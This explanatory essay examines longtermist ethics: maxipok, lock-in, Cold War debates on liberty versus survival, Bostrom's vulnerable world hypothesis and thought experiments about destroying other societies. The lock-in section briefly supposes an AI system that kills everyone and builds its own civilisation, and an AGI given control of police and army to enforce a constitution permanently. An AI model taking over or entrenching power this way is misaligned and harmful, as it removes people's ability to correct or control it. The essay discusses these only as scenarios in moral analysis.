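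But some selfish desires may never be satisfied, such as a desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Competition to be the richest can also use up unlimited wealth. And people who do spend their money on moral causes may be mistaken about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine, for example, people building endless temples to their god.

Today's moral agreement is also a poor guide to whether people will agree in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain in their Forethought essay that people with very different values can agree on health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose. With much better technology, someone who valued only pleasure might want to create minds that felt uniform bliss, while someone who valued the satisfaction of preferences might think those minds lacked nearly everything worth having. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual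 errors, but people who started with different values might still reach different conclusions.

These are good reasons to doubt that survivors will reach a near-best future. They are weaker evidence against Dichotomy, because a dictator who ignored morality might create a future worth almost nothing, which would belong in the bad group. MacAskill and Assadi's argument also requires that futures between the two groups be reasonably likely.

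### An upper limit on value

A near-best future would be easier to reach if there were a fairly low limit on how good a future could be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of 100 billion very happy people, with wide freedom, no war and a restored natural world. They would not trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of an even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Refusing this gamble implies only that the utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the better future. But MacAskill also said in Tremlett's symposium that it seemed wrong to accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a similar utopia twenty times as large.

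To support Dichotomy, the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving societies to come near it, but high enough that the present world has not already done so. A further problem arises if the universe contains many alien civilisations, because humanity could then change the universe's total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens out is almost a straight line, so a person who accepted the limit would make nearly the same choices as someone who rejected it.

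MacAskill and Assadi also argue that badness has no such limit, since a world with ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times worse. Humanity could eventually reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is already close to the upper limit on goodness, using all those systems to create suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. If the chance of this were even slightly above one in 10²², humanity's survival would have negative expected value, and maxipok would be the wrong rule to follow.

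That calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, which many people hope to avoid doing by limiting how good a world can be. They could also limit how bad a world can be, but MacAskill and Assadi find this very implausible, because however bad a hellish world is, a much larger one could be twice as bad. MacAskill said in the symposium that he considered the whole subject "a mess" and had no positive view he was excited about.

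### When only the best uses of resources matter

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value open to humanity. This might strengthen the case for maxipok. MacAskill's average of 10% could mean that every future in which humanity survives achieves 10% of the possible value, or that one in ten is near-best and the rest are almost worthless.

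MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If only pleasure matters, for example, it might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as other likely uses of resources, a society that makes it will have a far more valuable future than any society that doesn't. Even so, a participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could be far better than today's world.

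There is some evidence that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may work similarly.

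MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Preferring the guarantee implies that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine much greater happiness. Evolution had more reason to give humans intense pain than intense joy, because an injury can end a person's chances of having children within minutes, while nothing can improve those chances as much so quickly. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems right, since a survey that finds a factor of two is little evidence about a factor of a thousand.

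Even if valorium is that valuable, a future could fall between the two groups. If valorium-making societies control 30% of the stars and other societies produce almost nothing of value, the future will have about 30% of the best possible value. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future even though it wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. This argument works best if a few large powers divide up space. With thousands of independent societies, good and bad choices might average out, leaving people today with little influence over the result.

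MacAskill and Assadi add that nobody can be confident about any of these questions, and that giving some credence to theories without two groups makes intermediate futures more likely. Letting Dichotomy dominate the decision because the best futures are much more valuable if it is true would also mean giving even more weight to a theory on which valorium is 100,000 times as good as other uses, and more still to one on which it is ten billion times as good. Unless the probabilities of these theories fall quickly enough, the expected value becomes infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

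### Whether other changes last

Maxipok could also be right if the effects of every change except an existential catastrophe eventually fade. Empires and religions have come and gone, so a world government might too. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, if there were only a 10% chance that the 5% loss would be permanent, and a temporary loss hardly mattered, the expected loss would be 0.5%. That is less than the one-percentage-point gain in survival, so the world government would be worth having. The loss would equal the gain if the chance of permanence were 20%.

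If only extinction had lasting effects, the right advice would be to keep civilisation going in some form, which is narrower than maxipok. An AI system that killed everyone might build a lasting civilisation of its own. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the far future must believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which means believing that some lasting differences in quality are predictable.

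In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that even human extinction might make less difference to the far future than it seems. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might matter about 75% less for the far future. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen was more doubtful that evolution would produce another technological culture.

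MacAskill and Assadi's main answer is *lock-in*, in which civilisation enters, or starts moving towards, a state it is extremely unlikely to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It might result from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A world power could build an AGI whose goal was to enforce a constitution, then give it control of the police and army. Copies stored in many places would protect it from destruction, and officials could consult the original version to check that later ones had the same goals.

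Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design later generations to share their values. Space settlement could entrench power too, even without a single ruler. If distance makes a star system much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that claim systems first might keep them permanently.

A regime does not need all of this technology from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

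Mogensen's instinct was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, while MacAskill thought lock-in quite a bit more likely, but neither offered a calculation. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that some changes could last but objects that MacAskill has not shown that we can predict which would be good. For example, immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes, or they might learn from them and become wiser. A treaty on space settlement could be harmful if, without it, people would later have written a better one with the help of superintelligent AI.

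This is a serious problem for anyone trying to choose humanity's permanent values, but a smaller one for those trying to keep the choice open. MacAskill and Assadi suggest temporary bans on claiming resources in space, and major treaties that expire unless governments renew them. They also want to stop any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. These measures could go wrong too, but they do not require anyone to know now what the best future looks like.

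### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Defenders of maxipok can reply that one bad recommendation does not refute a rule of thumb, which only needs to guide people well more often than the other rules they might use. MacAskill and Assadi criticise the stronger claim that, in the most important decisions for the long-term future, any action that does nearly the most good also reduces existential risk by nearly as much as possible. Bostrom may never have accepted this claim, though in 2013 he described maxipok as "a strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns".

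Maxipok could work well even if Dichotomy is not strictly true. If most permanent changes with predictable bad effects would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, they would be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would already count them. But nobody has shown that most such changes would be that bad, and the world government in the example would not be.

Maxipok also makes cooperation easier. Rival governments that disagree about what a good society is can still agree to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker who took part in the symposium, said trajectory changes could look like "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

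Bostrom valued a simple rule partly because making a principle more accurate can make it useless. One could keep weakening maxipok until it became just "do what is best", which is true but gives no guidance. But in his reply to Beckstead, he accepted that global values and cooperation might vary continuously and affect the long-term future accordingly.

The decomposition suggests that maxipok is safest to use when a policy would change little besides the chance of survival. Tracking asteroids or stockpiling vaccines would hardly change how people are governed, so nearly all of the long-term benefit would come from making survival more likely. A world government or permanent mass surveillance would prevent catastrophes by changing who holds power, so they could do lasting harm that maxipok leaves out.

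## Liberty, justice and the needs of people alive now

People might object to permanent mass surveillance even if it did no harm to the long-term future, because they want to be free themselves. This conflict between safety and liberty was extreme during the Cold War, when some people in the West thought they might have to choose between communist rule and a serious risk of nuclear extinction.

### Hook and Russell

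The philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell argued about this choice in 1958 in the American magazine *The New Leader*. According to the Russell Archives, the April issue contained Hook's "Foreign Policy for Survival". In July the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Russell wanted nuclear disarmament. *Christianity Today*, which was hostile to such views, repeated a report that he expected this to bring communist domination but preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war.

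Russell's main premise was that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Russell (1961) wrote in *Has Man a Future?* that the dreadful tyrannies of the past had in time "been reformed or swept away". Even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, or anti-communism as bad as Stalinists claimed, he argued, later generations could improve it if humanity survived. He also denied that a nuclear war could preserve liberty. When the American revolutionary Patrick Henry asked for liberty or death, his death might have helped other people become free, but Russell thought the best possible result of a nuclear war would be harsh governments rationing every necessity.

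Hook (1962) doubted that anyone could overthrow a communist regime once it had no rivals. People had resisted Hitler while other countries were still free or still hostile to him. A communist dictatorship also organises its own underground groups to destroy the real resistance. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that refused to hand over its resistance fighters. Hook expected the people who had argued for disarmament to argue for obeying, on the grounds that the fighters would die anyway and handing them over would save the children.

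Hook also denied that the West had to choose between war and surrender. He thought the balance of terror could last until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls. *The Quick and the Dead*, a magazine editorial from May 1958, similarly argued that imaginative diplomacy was more likely than arms to settle the contest. Hook warned that surrender might not bring safety, and that the West could end up "both Red and Dead". His warning was reasonable, since China and the Soviet Union, both communist and nuclear-armed, fought each other on their border in 1969.

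Russell was less confident that the balance of terror could last. Flights of birds, and once the moon, had looked like Soviet missiles on American radar, and bombers had taken off before anyone noticed the error. He thought war was unlikely in any given month but almost certain if the Cold War went on long enough. At a constant risk of 1% a year, for example, the chance of war within fifty years would be about 40%.

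The choice between surrender and resistance depends heavily on whether a world tyranny would end. Suppose a free future is worth 1, extinction and permanent tyranny are both worth 0, surrender removes all risk of nuclear war, and resistance preserves freedom unless it leads to extinction. If people under the tyranny would have a 90% chance of eventually recovering their freedom, surrender is worth 0.9, so resistance is better only if its risk of extinction is below 10%. If their chance of recovery is only 10%, resistance is better at any risk below 90%. That 90% limit falls to 45% if permanent tyranny is worth half as much as a free future.

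The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a nuclear war. This supports Russell's view that tyrannies end, but it is weak evidence against Hook, because the Soviet government always had powerful rivals. It also does not show that the balance of terror was safe, since people can survive a high risk by luck.

Besides making predictions, Hook appealed to the debt owed to earlier generations. If people were now willing to live under a brutal dictatorship, he argued, those who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to die "fighting evils *you* find perfectly tolerable to live under". Ord treats this debt as a reason to keep humanity alive, whereas Hook treats it as a reason to risk death for the freedom earlier generations defended. Hook's argument is much weaker if nobody would survive the war, because the earlier sacrifices would then have preserved nothing. He thought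 there would be survivors, and called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life.

Russell also argued that, whether or not tyrannies end, no one had a right to kill people in India and Africa out of dislike for communism. They wanted no part in the quarrel but would also die in a nuclear war, and he thought democracy would require their consent. This is a strong objection to a Western government that treats the risk as its own to take. But on Hook's assumptions, a Western surrender would endanger those countries too, because they would also lose their freedom if one power gained a monopoly of nuclear weapons.

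### Jaspers on a life worth living

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers refused to put survival above freedom. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), he treated nuclear war and totalitarian rule as equally serious threats. A review in TIME's *Books* (1961) quotes him: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

In *Nuclear existentialism*, Bousquet (2024) explains that Jaspers regarded freedom as a condition of a truly human life. Jaspers therefore rejected surrendering to totalitarianism to avoid nuclear war, and held that people may risk even "all life" for the sake of a life worth living. He hoped to escape both totalitarianism and nuclear war. He thought a nuclear war would eventually come unless people abolished war, which required a moral change in individuals. Fear of the bomb, he thought, might help bring about that change. Even then, he believed, the danger of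 humanity destroying itself would never disappear, and each generation would have to overcome it again.

Jonas's ban on gambling with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" does not clearly favor either risking nuclear war, which gambles with humanity's existence, or accepting totalitarian rule, which gambles with its essence. Jaspers thought neither loss was certain, since a nuclear war might leave survivors and people under totalitarian rule might eventually recover their freedom. If both disasters might be temporary, the chance of recovering from each matters, and there is no obvious reason to expect the two chances to be equal.

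Jaspers strongly influenced the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who nevertheless thought that nuclear war would make sacrifice meaningless. As Bousquet describes the argument, people can give their lives for a cause and hope that others will remember them and continue what they began. A war that destroyed society would leave nobody to do so. A defender of Jaspers could answer that some acts are worthwhile even if they have no lasting effect, such as refusing to betray a friend an hour before an asteroid kills you both.

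That reply justifies risking only one's own life. Millions of people under Hitler and Stalin loved their children, enjoyed their friends and wanted to go on living. Jaspers could reasonably prefer death to a life like theirs, but it's much harder to see why his preference should decide whether they live.

### An easily made weapon of mass destruction

Hook and Jaspers feared a tyranny that an enemy might impose. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom described a danger that could give free societies a reason to impose universal surveillance on themselves. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its present "semi-anarchic default condition".

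Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the three features of that condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries cannot reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

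In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that scientists in the 1930s or 1940s had discovered a simple way to make nuclear weapons. The real Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but nobody could have known beforehand that the work would be so difficult. Nielsen points out that electricity containing as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only around $50,000.

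Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires could not burn there, so its inhabitants might find the idea of fire absurd. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how ignorance could be protecting a civilisation without it realising.

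Ordinary policing would not be enough against such a weapon, because the threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people today, would use a weapon that could destroy civilisation. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each of them, the chance of stopping all 800 would be about one in 3,100. Raising the chance of stopping each person to 99.9% would make it 45%, and raising it to 99.99% would make it 92%. The police would therefore have to watch nearly everyone, since they would not know in advance who the 800 were. They would also need every country to cooperate, because an attack could come from a single unmonitored country.

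Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them. He argues that very effective preventive policing and strong global governance would together stabilise most such dangers. But he calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. According to Nielsen, Bostrom says several times that his solution is extreme, and it is best considered when the hypothesis is very likely to be true and the dangerous technology is close.

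Bostrom also recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, scientists could refuse to work on biological weapons and instead improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks. This would restrict some research without requiring surveillance of everyone. It wouldn't be enough if someone discovered the dangerous technology anyway, but it could give people time to prepare a defence.

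Nielsen compares Bostrom's solution to saving the world and then having to live under Big Brother. A tyrant who controlled the system could make that permanent. Hook worried that a regime would need to threaten whole communities to catch its opponents, but the Panopticon's officers could find them before they organised. Officers who can use the system to stop a terrorist from preparing an attack could also use it to stop a journalist from investigating the police.

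This risk is especially important because Bostrom's hypothesis concerns the devastation of civilisation, from which survivors might recover. Suppose a new weapon has a 5% chance of devastating civilisation, and survivors would fail to rebuild in one case out of five. The existential risk is then 1%. If surveillance were certain to prevent the attack but had a 2% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny that destroyed most of humanity's potential, it would double the existential risk. Surveillance might still be worth having to save the people the attack would kill, but not as a way to reduce existential risk.

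Nielsen asks whether people could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees of liberty as well as protection from catastrophe. He finds it encouraging that most present systems have little outside oversight, little competition, and few checks by organisations with different motives, because this leaves much to improve. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. The comparison is of limited use because Apple cannot imprison its customers and they can buy another company's phone, whereas nobody could leave a system that covered the whole world.

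### Poverty and oppression

The philosopher Peter Singer, in an essay that Common Dreams (2021) republished, credits the critic Phil Torres with the point that longtermism can shrink problems other than extinction "to almost nothing". About 5 million children under five die each year. Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, preventing all those deaths for a year would be worth as much as cutting existential risk by one twenty-millionth of a percentage point. A government following this arithmetic would let the children die for an extremely small gain in safety, although a longtermist can reply that the arithmetic does not make any child's life less valuable.

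Singer also fears that such an important goal could seem to justify anything. Marx never expected a government to terrorise people in his name, but Lenin and Stalin used his vision of communism to justify their crimes. Singer does not suggest that today's longtermists would tolerate atrocities. He recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now or in the near future. He argues that reducing poverty and improving education are as likely as almost anything else to improve the outcome if this is a decisive period in history, and will have done good even if it is not.

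The second half of this argument is plainly right, but the first half needs evidence that Singer does not give. A vaccine factory may do more than a school to prevent an extinction-level pandemic. His advice works best for projects that both reduce existential risk and help people alive now. Better disease monitoring, which Bostrom also favours, would help stop ordinary epidemics even if nobody ever made an extinction-level pathogen. A sealed shelter built to restart civilisation would do almost nothing for poor people today, so a government deciding whether to build one still has to weigh their needs against the reduction in risk.

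The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), doubts that this kind of weighing can deal properly with injustice. She criticises Ord and MacAskill for asking whether climate change would cause extinction instead of concentrating on the people it is already killing and displacing. Ord describes 13 degrees of warming as an unprecedented global calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary argues that ranking dangers this way makes enormous suffering seem relatively unimportant, and that much of that suffering falls on Indigenous people and others whom earlier injustices have made vulnerable.

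Crary also objects that longtermists try to judge well-being from no particular standpoint, as if they could look at the whole universe at once. She argues that people cannot understand racism or the dispossession of Indigenous peoples without knowing their history and how institutions sustain them. She also criticises longtermists for not questioning an economic system that she thinks helps cause the disasters they fear. She adds that movements for social and environmental justice were working for a liveable future long before anyone used the word "longtermism".

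Crary reports that some effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, reply that their principles allow them to support social movements and use evidence from sociology and political theory. She also reports that MacAskill presents longtermism as an extension of the ideals behind civil rights and women's suffrage. He calls the harm that climate change could do to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice", and says that solving the problem requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary answers that effective altruists cannot recognise systematic injustice from their detached point of view, and that MacAskill's practical advice, to donate to effective charities, does not match his talk of changing the system.

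Crary is right that a calculation can leave out what makes a situation unjust, but that doesn't show that it can't be included. Someone who has studied the history of colonialism carefully may still have to divide a budget between flood defences and pandemic preparation, and Crary gives no method for doing that. Poor and oppressed people would also die if humanity went extinct, and they would probably have the least protection in a smaller disaster, so they have an interest in preventing such disasters as well as in having their present needs met.

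Her criticism of Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis is harder to answer. He argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries were generally more innovative and economically productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and saying that public health work should generally give priority to worse-off countries. The note does not fully answer the criticism. Suppose every life has an intrinsic value of 1, but the far-future effects of saving someone add 1,000 in a rich country and 500 in a poor one. The totals are 1,001 and 501, so the equal intrinsic values hardly affect the decision. Saving lives is usually much cheaper in poor countries, which could reverse the ranking, but then the equal treatment of people in those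 countries depends on how much it costs to save them.

### Something left to achieve

In *Would some moral/virtue intuitions prefer small but non-zero x-risk?*, Max Daniel constructs an unusual argument for keeping a small existential risk, although he rejects it. People often admire a success more if failure was possible. If one generation permanently removed all existential risk, later generations could no longer help to save humanity and would only be following a course their ancestors had set.

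Daniel imagines parents who secretly guarantee their daughter a brilliant career in whatever field she chooses. When she goes climbing, invisible drones are ready to save her from any fatal fall. He also imagines a family business whose founder has made sure it can never go bankrupt, although her heirs believe they have rescued it several times. What the daughter and the heirs achieve seems to count for less because they could not have failed. By analogy, it might be better to leave later generations a little danger.

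Daniel gives several reasons for rejecting this conclusion. The feeling behind it may concern how much praise people deserve rather than how good the outcome is. It may also be wrong to think that people deserve credit only if they could have failed. Suppose someone decides to tell the truth, but a hidden device would have forced them to tell it if they had decided to lie. They could not have failed, but they still seem to deserve credit. Even if certainty did take away some value, the gain in safety would probably be worth much more. People are also very unlikely to reduce the risk so completely that it would stay at exactly zero whatever later generations did. If it stayed low only because those generations kept working on it, they would still have something to accomplish.

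One reader in the online discussion answered that a 1% risk of extinction reduces the expected value of everything afterwards by 1%, so the achievement of overcoming it would have to be worth more than that. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the loss is 10¹⁴ expected lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it is still 80 million expected deaths. The loss is greater if every generation is to face its own 1% risk, because humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations.

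The reader, a new parent, added that a child can achieve plenty by climbing higher than before even if someone has made sure she cannot fall to her death. Later generations could likewise cure diseases, write music and make their societies fairer without any danger of extinction.

### Where a fixed limit makes sense

A fixed limit forbids a particular sacrifice however much safety it would bring. The value of achievement cannot justify such a limit, because people have no right to keep others in danger so that rescuing them will be an accomplishment. Relieving poverty matters far more than achievement, but it too should be weighed against safety. In normal times, a government could sensibly guarantee everyone food and basic medicine before spending money on remote dangers. It would have to relax this rule if an extinction-level pandemic were about to begin, since the pandemic would kill the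 people the guarantee was meant to protect.

Justice is a better reason to limit whom a government may sacrifice. The most obvious limit is a ban on killing innocent people. Another would forbid a government to value people's lives less because they are poor or contribute less to the far future. A government can obey this rule and still decide how much to spend on safety. Russell's demand for consent is harder to turn into a fixed limit, because if everyone exposed to any risk had to agree to it, one person could stop the world from building a system to deflect asteroids.

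Most liberties also have to be weighed against safety. Many people accept quarantine during an epidemic and bans on private stocks of plutonium, and a greater danger could justify stricter rules. The case for a fixed limit is stronger for free elections, independent courts and a free press, because people need them to end a surveillance programme that turns out to be unnecessary or abusive. Even this limit may need an exception if suspending an election is the only way to prevent the destruction of civilisation. A law could limit the exception by making emergency powers expire after a few months unless an elected parliament renews them.

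## Destroying other societies to protect one's own

A ban on killing innocent people is easy to accept when breaking it would save only a few others, but harder to accept when obeying it might let humanity die out. Several writers have tested the ban with imaginary cases in which one society can make itself, or everyone, safer by destroying another.

### A doomsday weapon in Germany

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström imagines the head of the CIA warning the US president that a madman somewhere in Germany is working on a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The CIA does not know his name or where in Germany he is. Häggström worries that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

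The attack would kill Germany's roughly 84 million inhabitants. The odds are one in a million, as in Häggström's example of the AI release, so the attack would prevent 8,000 expected deaths if only living people count, or about one for every 10,000 people it killed. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people count too, it would prevent 10 billion expected deaths, about 119 times the number it caused. The expected deaths prevented would equal the deaths caused if about 8.4 × 10¹³ lives were at stake, because a millionth of that is 84 million.

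Risk aversion would not change the first result. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on the safety of a particle collider, argues that for anyone who is neutral or averse to risk, a chance p of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing a fraction p of the world's population. The figure of 8,000 deaths is therefore a minimum. But a president who counted only living people would have to consider the danger 10,000 times as bad as this minimum before the attack looked worthwhile.

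Thorstad's point about later dangers weakens the second result. If each century has a billion lives and a constant 0.1% risk of extinction, the attack would prevent only a million expected deaths. To prevent 84 million, the risk would have to be below about one in 84,000 per century.

Häggström also suggests that destroying Germany would raise the risk of extinction through nuclear war by more than one in a million. For example, if the attack had a 1% chance of starting a global nuclear war, and such a war had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, the attack would add a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the risk it removed. But Häggström doubts that every world leader would understand this, and one can change the story so that no wider war is possible. He refuses on principle to attack, however much future value is at stake.

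In *Harbingers of Doom*, a hostile series of blog posts about the book, the reviewer complains that Häggström refuses to bomb Germany but still uses expected values elsewhere. These positions are consistent, just as a hospital can use survival statistics to choose a scanner without considering whether to kill a patient for their organs. The reviewer also claims that Bostrom would find it trivial to decide to attack, but Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb.

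Phil Torres has used this case against longtermism in general. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres argues that the view contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe" and points out that Bostrom called the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

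Haydn Belfield replies in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. He adds that people can be longtermists without being utilitarians, and that longtermists put a high priority on peace and disarmament. Longtermists can indeed accept a ban on killing innocent people. But for those who do not, counting future people can change the decision. A utilitarian who counted only living people would reject the attack on Germany because it would kill 10,000 times as many people as it could be expected to save, while one who counted 10¹⁶ future people would approve it.

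### A ban with exceptions

Häggström's refusal is an example of a *side constraint*, a moral rule that forbids certain acts even when they would produce more good. His version has no exceptions, which is also hard to accept, because it would forbid killing one innocent person even if doing so were certain to save the other 8 billion.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* describes a popular compromise in which the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for giving them benefits of a similar size, but can be outweighed. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to save three, but permissible to kill one to save billions.

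This compromise does not protect Germany if people apply it to expected deaths. Suppose causing a death counts 1,000 times as much as preventing one. The attack would then be wrong if there will be 10¹⁶ future people, but right if there will be more than 8.4 × 10¹⁶. Bostrom has considered a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future lives, most of them in computer simulations, and no plausible multiplier would make the attack wrong on those figures.

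It would be better to require that the killing be likely to work. In the example of killing one person to save billions, the killing is assumed to work, whereas destroying Germany has only a one in a million chance of saving anyone. A ban on killing can allow an exception in the first case without allowing one whenever a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number gives a large enough total. It is hard to say exactly how likely the rescue must be, but one in a million is far too low.

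### Attackers and bystanders

Most people would let the president kill the madman if there were no gentler way to stop him, because he is threatening everyone else. But the other 84 million people in Germany aren't threatening anyone. The chance that any given person in Germany is the madman and would succeed is about one in 84 trillion, and no ordinary idea of self-defence permits killing someone over so small a risk.

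The same arithmetic applies to one's own country. If the madman were hiding in the United States, and 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake, it would favour killing all of the roughly 340 million people there, so a president who would destroy Germany but not the United States is not following it.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described a case much closer to self-defence. Suppose a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon be able to do the same, and using such machines to make self-copying devices that destroy the biosphere will be much easier than making a defence against them. Most countries agree to limit and monitor the technology, but a few refuse. Bostrom would first try pressure and persuasion. If those failed, he would accept force, including a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign country. He argued that developing the technology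 without enough regulation would itself be an act of aggression, since it would endanger the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions".

Bostrom's conditions rule out the attack on Germany. He discusses a case in which inaction would probably lead to an existential catastrophe, and he wants no more force than is needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He also suggests compensating the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility.

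A strike on the laboratory might kill cleaners and neighbours, but it would still succeed if they all escaped. The attack on Germany would fail if everyone escaped, because the madman would be among them. Bostrom's definition of aggression is the weaker part of his argument, because a government that wants to hold back a rival could easily describe the rival's research in the same terms.

### Hanson's two genocides

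The economist Robin Hanson considers destruction on a larger scale in *Space vs. Time Genocide*. In his "space" case, many civilisations with diverse values share the galaxy, and humanity knows little about them. If nobody interferes, they will expand until they reach a stalemate, each controlling a different part. Humanity then gets the chance to destroy all the others and take over the galaxy. The destruction would be mild, either a sudden and unexpected death or sterility that lets a last generation live out its life. The plan has about a 5% chance of failing, which would destroy every civilisation in the galaxy, including humanity.

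In the "time" case, humanity's descendants would naturally develop different behaviour and values as their technology and surroundings changed, just as our ancestors did. People today can try to prevent any such change permanently. If they succeed, creatures much like us will exist instead of the unfamiliar descendants. There is again about a 5% chance that they fail, in which case all their descendants will be destroyed or live in a mostly worthless state.

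Hanson expects more people to accept the second plan, even though both prevent a similar number of unfamiliar beings from existing and replace them with a similar number of beings like us. He thinks this is because people know little about the far future, so they think of it abstractly, which makes them more idealistic and less inclined to compromise. They are then more willing to eliminate strangers, and to run a substantial risk, for an ideal. Hanson concludes that time genocide should be no more acceptable than space genocide.

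In *Is Time Us, Space Them?*, Hanson and Grace suggest another source for the difference. They compare 100,000 people living sustainably for a billion generations with a trillion people living on a thousand planets for only a hundred generations. Both civilisations contain 10¹⁴ lives, but they expect most people to admire the longer one more. They think humans evolved to see distant ancestors and descendants as allies and contemporaries as competitors, since siblings compete far more than grandparents and grandchildren do. They are inclined to reject this instinct as an accident of evolution.

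Even a slight prejudice against the unfamiliar beings can make either genocide the better choice on expected value. Suppose a future filled with people like us is worth 1, and the same future filled with unfamiliar beings is worth a. In the time case, doing nothing has an expected value of a, and intervening has an expected value of 0.95. The figures are nearly the same in the space case if humanity would otherwise hold only a tiny part of the galaxy. On expected value alone, anyone who thinks the unfamiliar beings' future is worth less than 95% as much as ours should intervene in both cases.

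However, the two cases also differ in that the aliens already exist, so killing them takes away lives they presumably want to keep. A plan that prevents the unfamiliar descendants from being born kills nobody. This difference is important on a person-affecting view. The sterility version makes it smaller, although the aliens would still lose the children they hoped to have. Hanson's comparison is therefore strongest against people who count unborn lives as a loss when they argue for preventing extinction, because they can hardly ignore the same loss when the descendants would have strange values.

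One reader of Hanson's post proposed a more selfish distinction, that civilisations existing at the same time can make deals to limit genocide, while future people can neither make deals nor harm us. This explains why space genocide might be more dangerous to attempt, but it gives no reason to think that wronging people is more acceptable when they cannot retaliate.

### Attacking out of fear

In Hanson's space case, humanity attacks in order to expand, but the moral question changes if it attacks out of fear. Suppose there is only one other civilisation, which is as large and as happy as ours and has a probability q of destroying us. A first strike would remove the threat, but would again have a 5% chance of destroying both civilisations. If humanity cares only about its own survival, it should strike whenever q is above 5%.

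Someone who values both civilisations equally, by contrast, always does better by waiting. Without a strike, the other civilisation is certain to survive and ours survives with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of surviving civilisations is 2 − q. Since q is at most 1, this is never less than 1, even if the other civilisation is certain to attack. With a strike, the expected number is 0.95.

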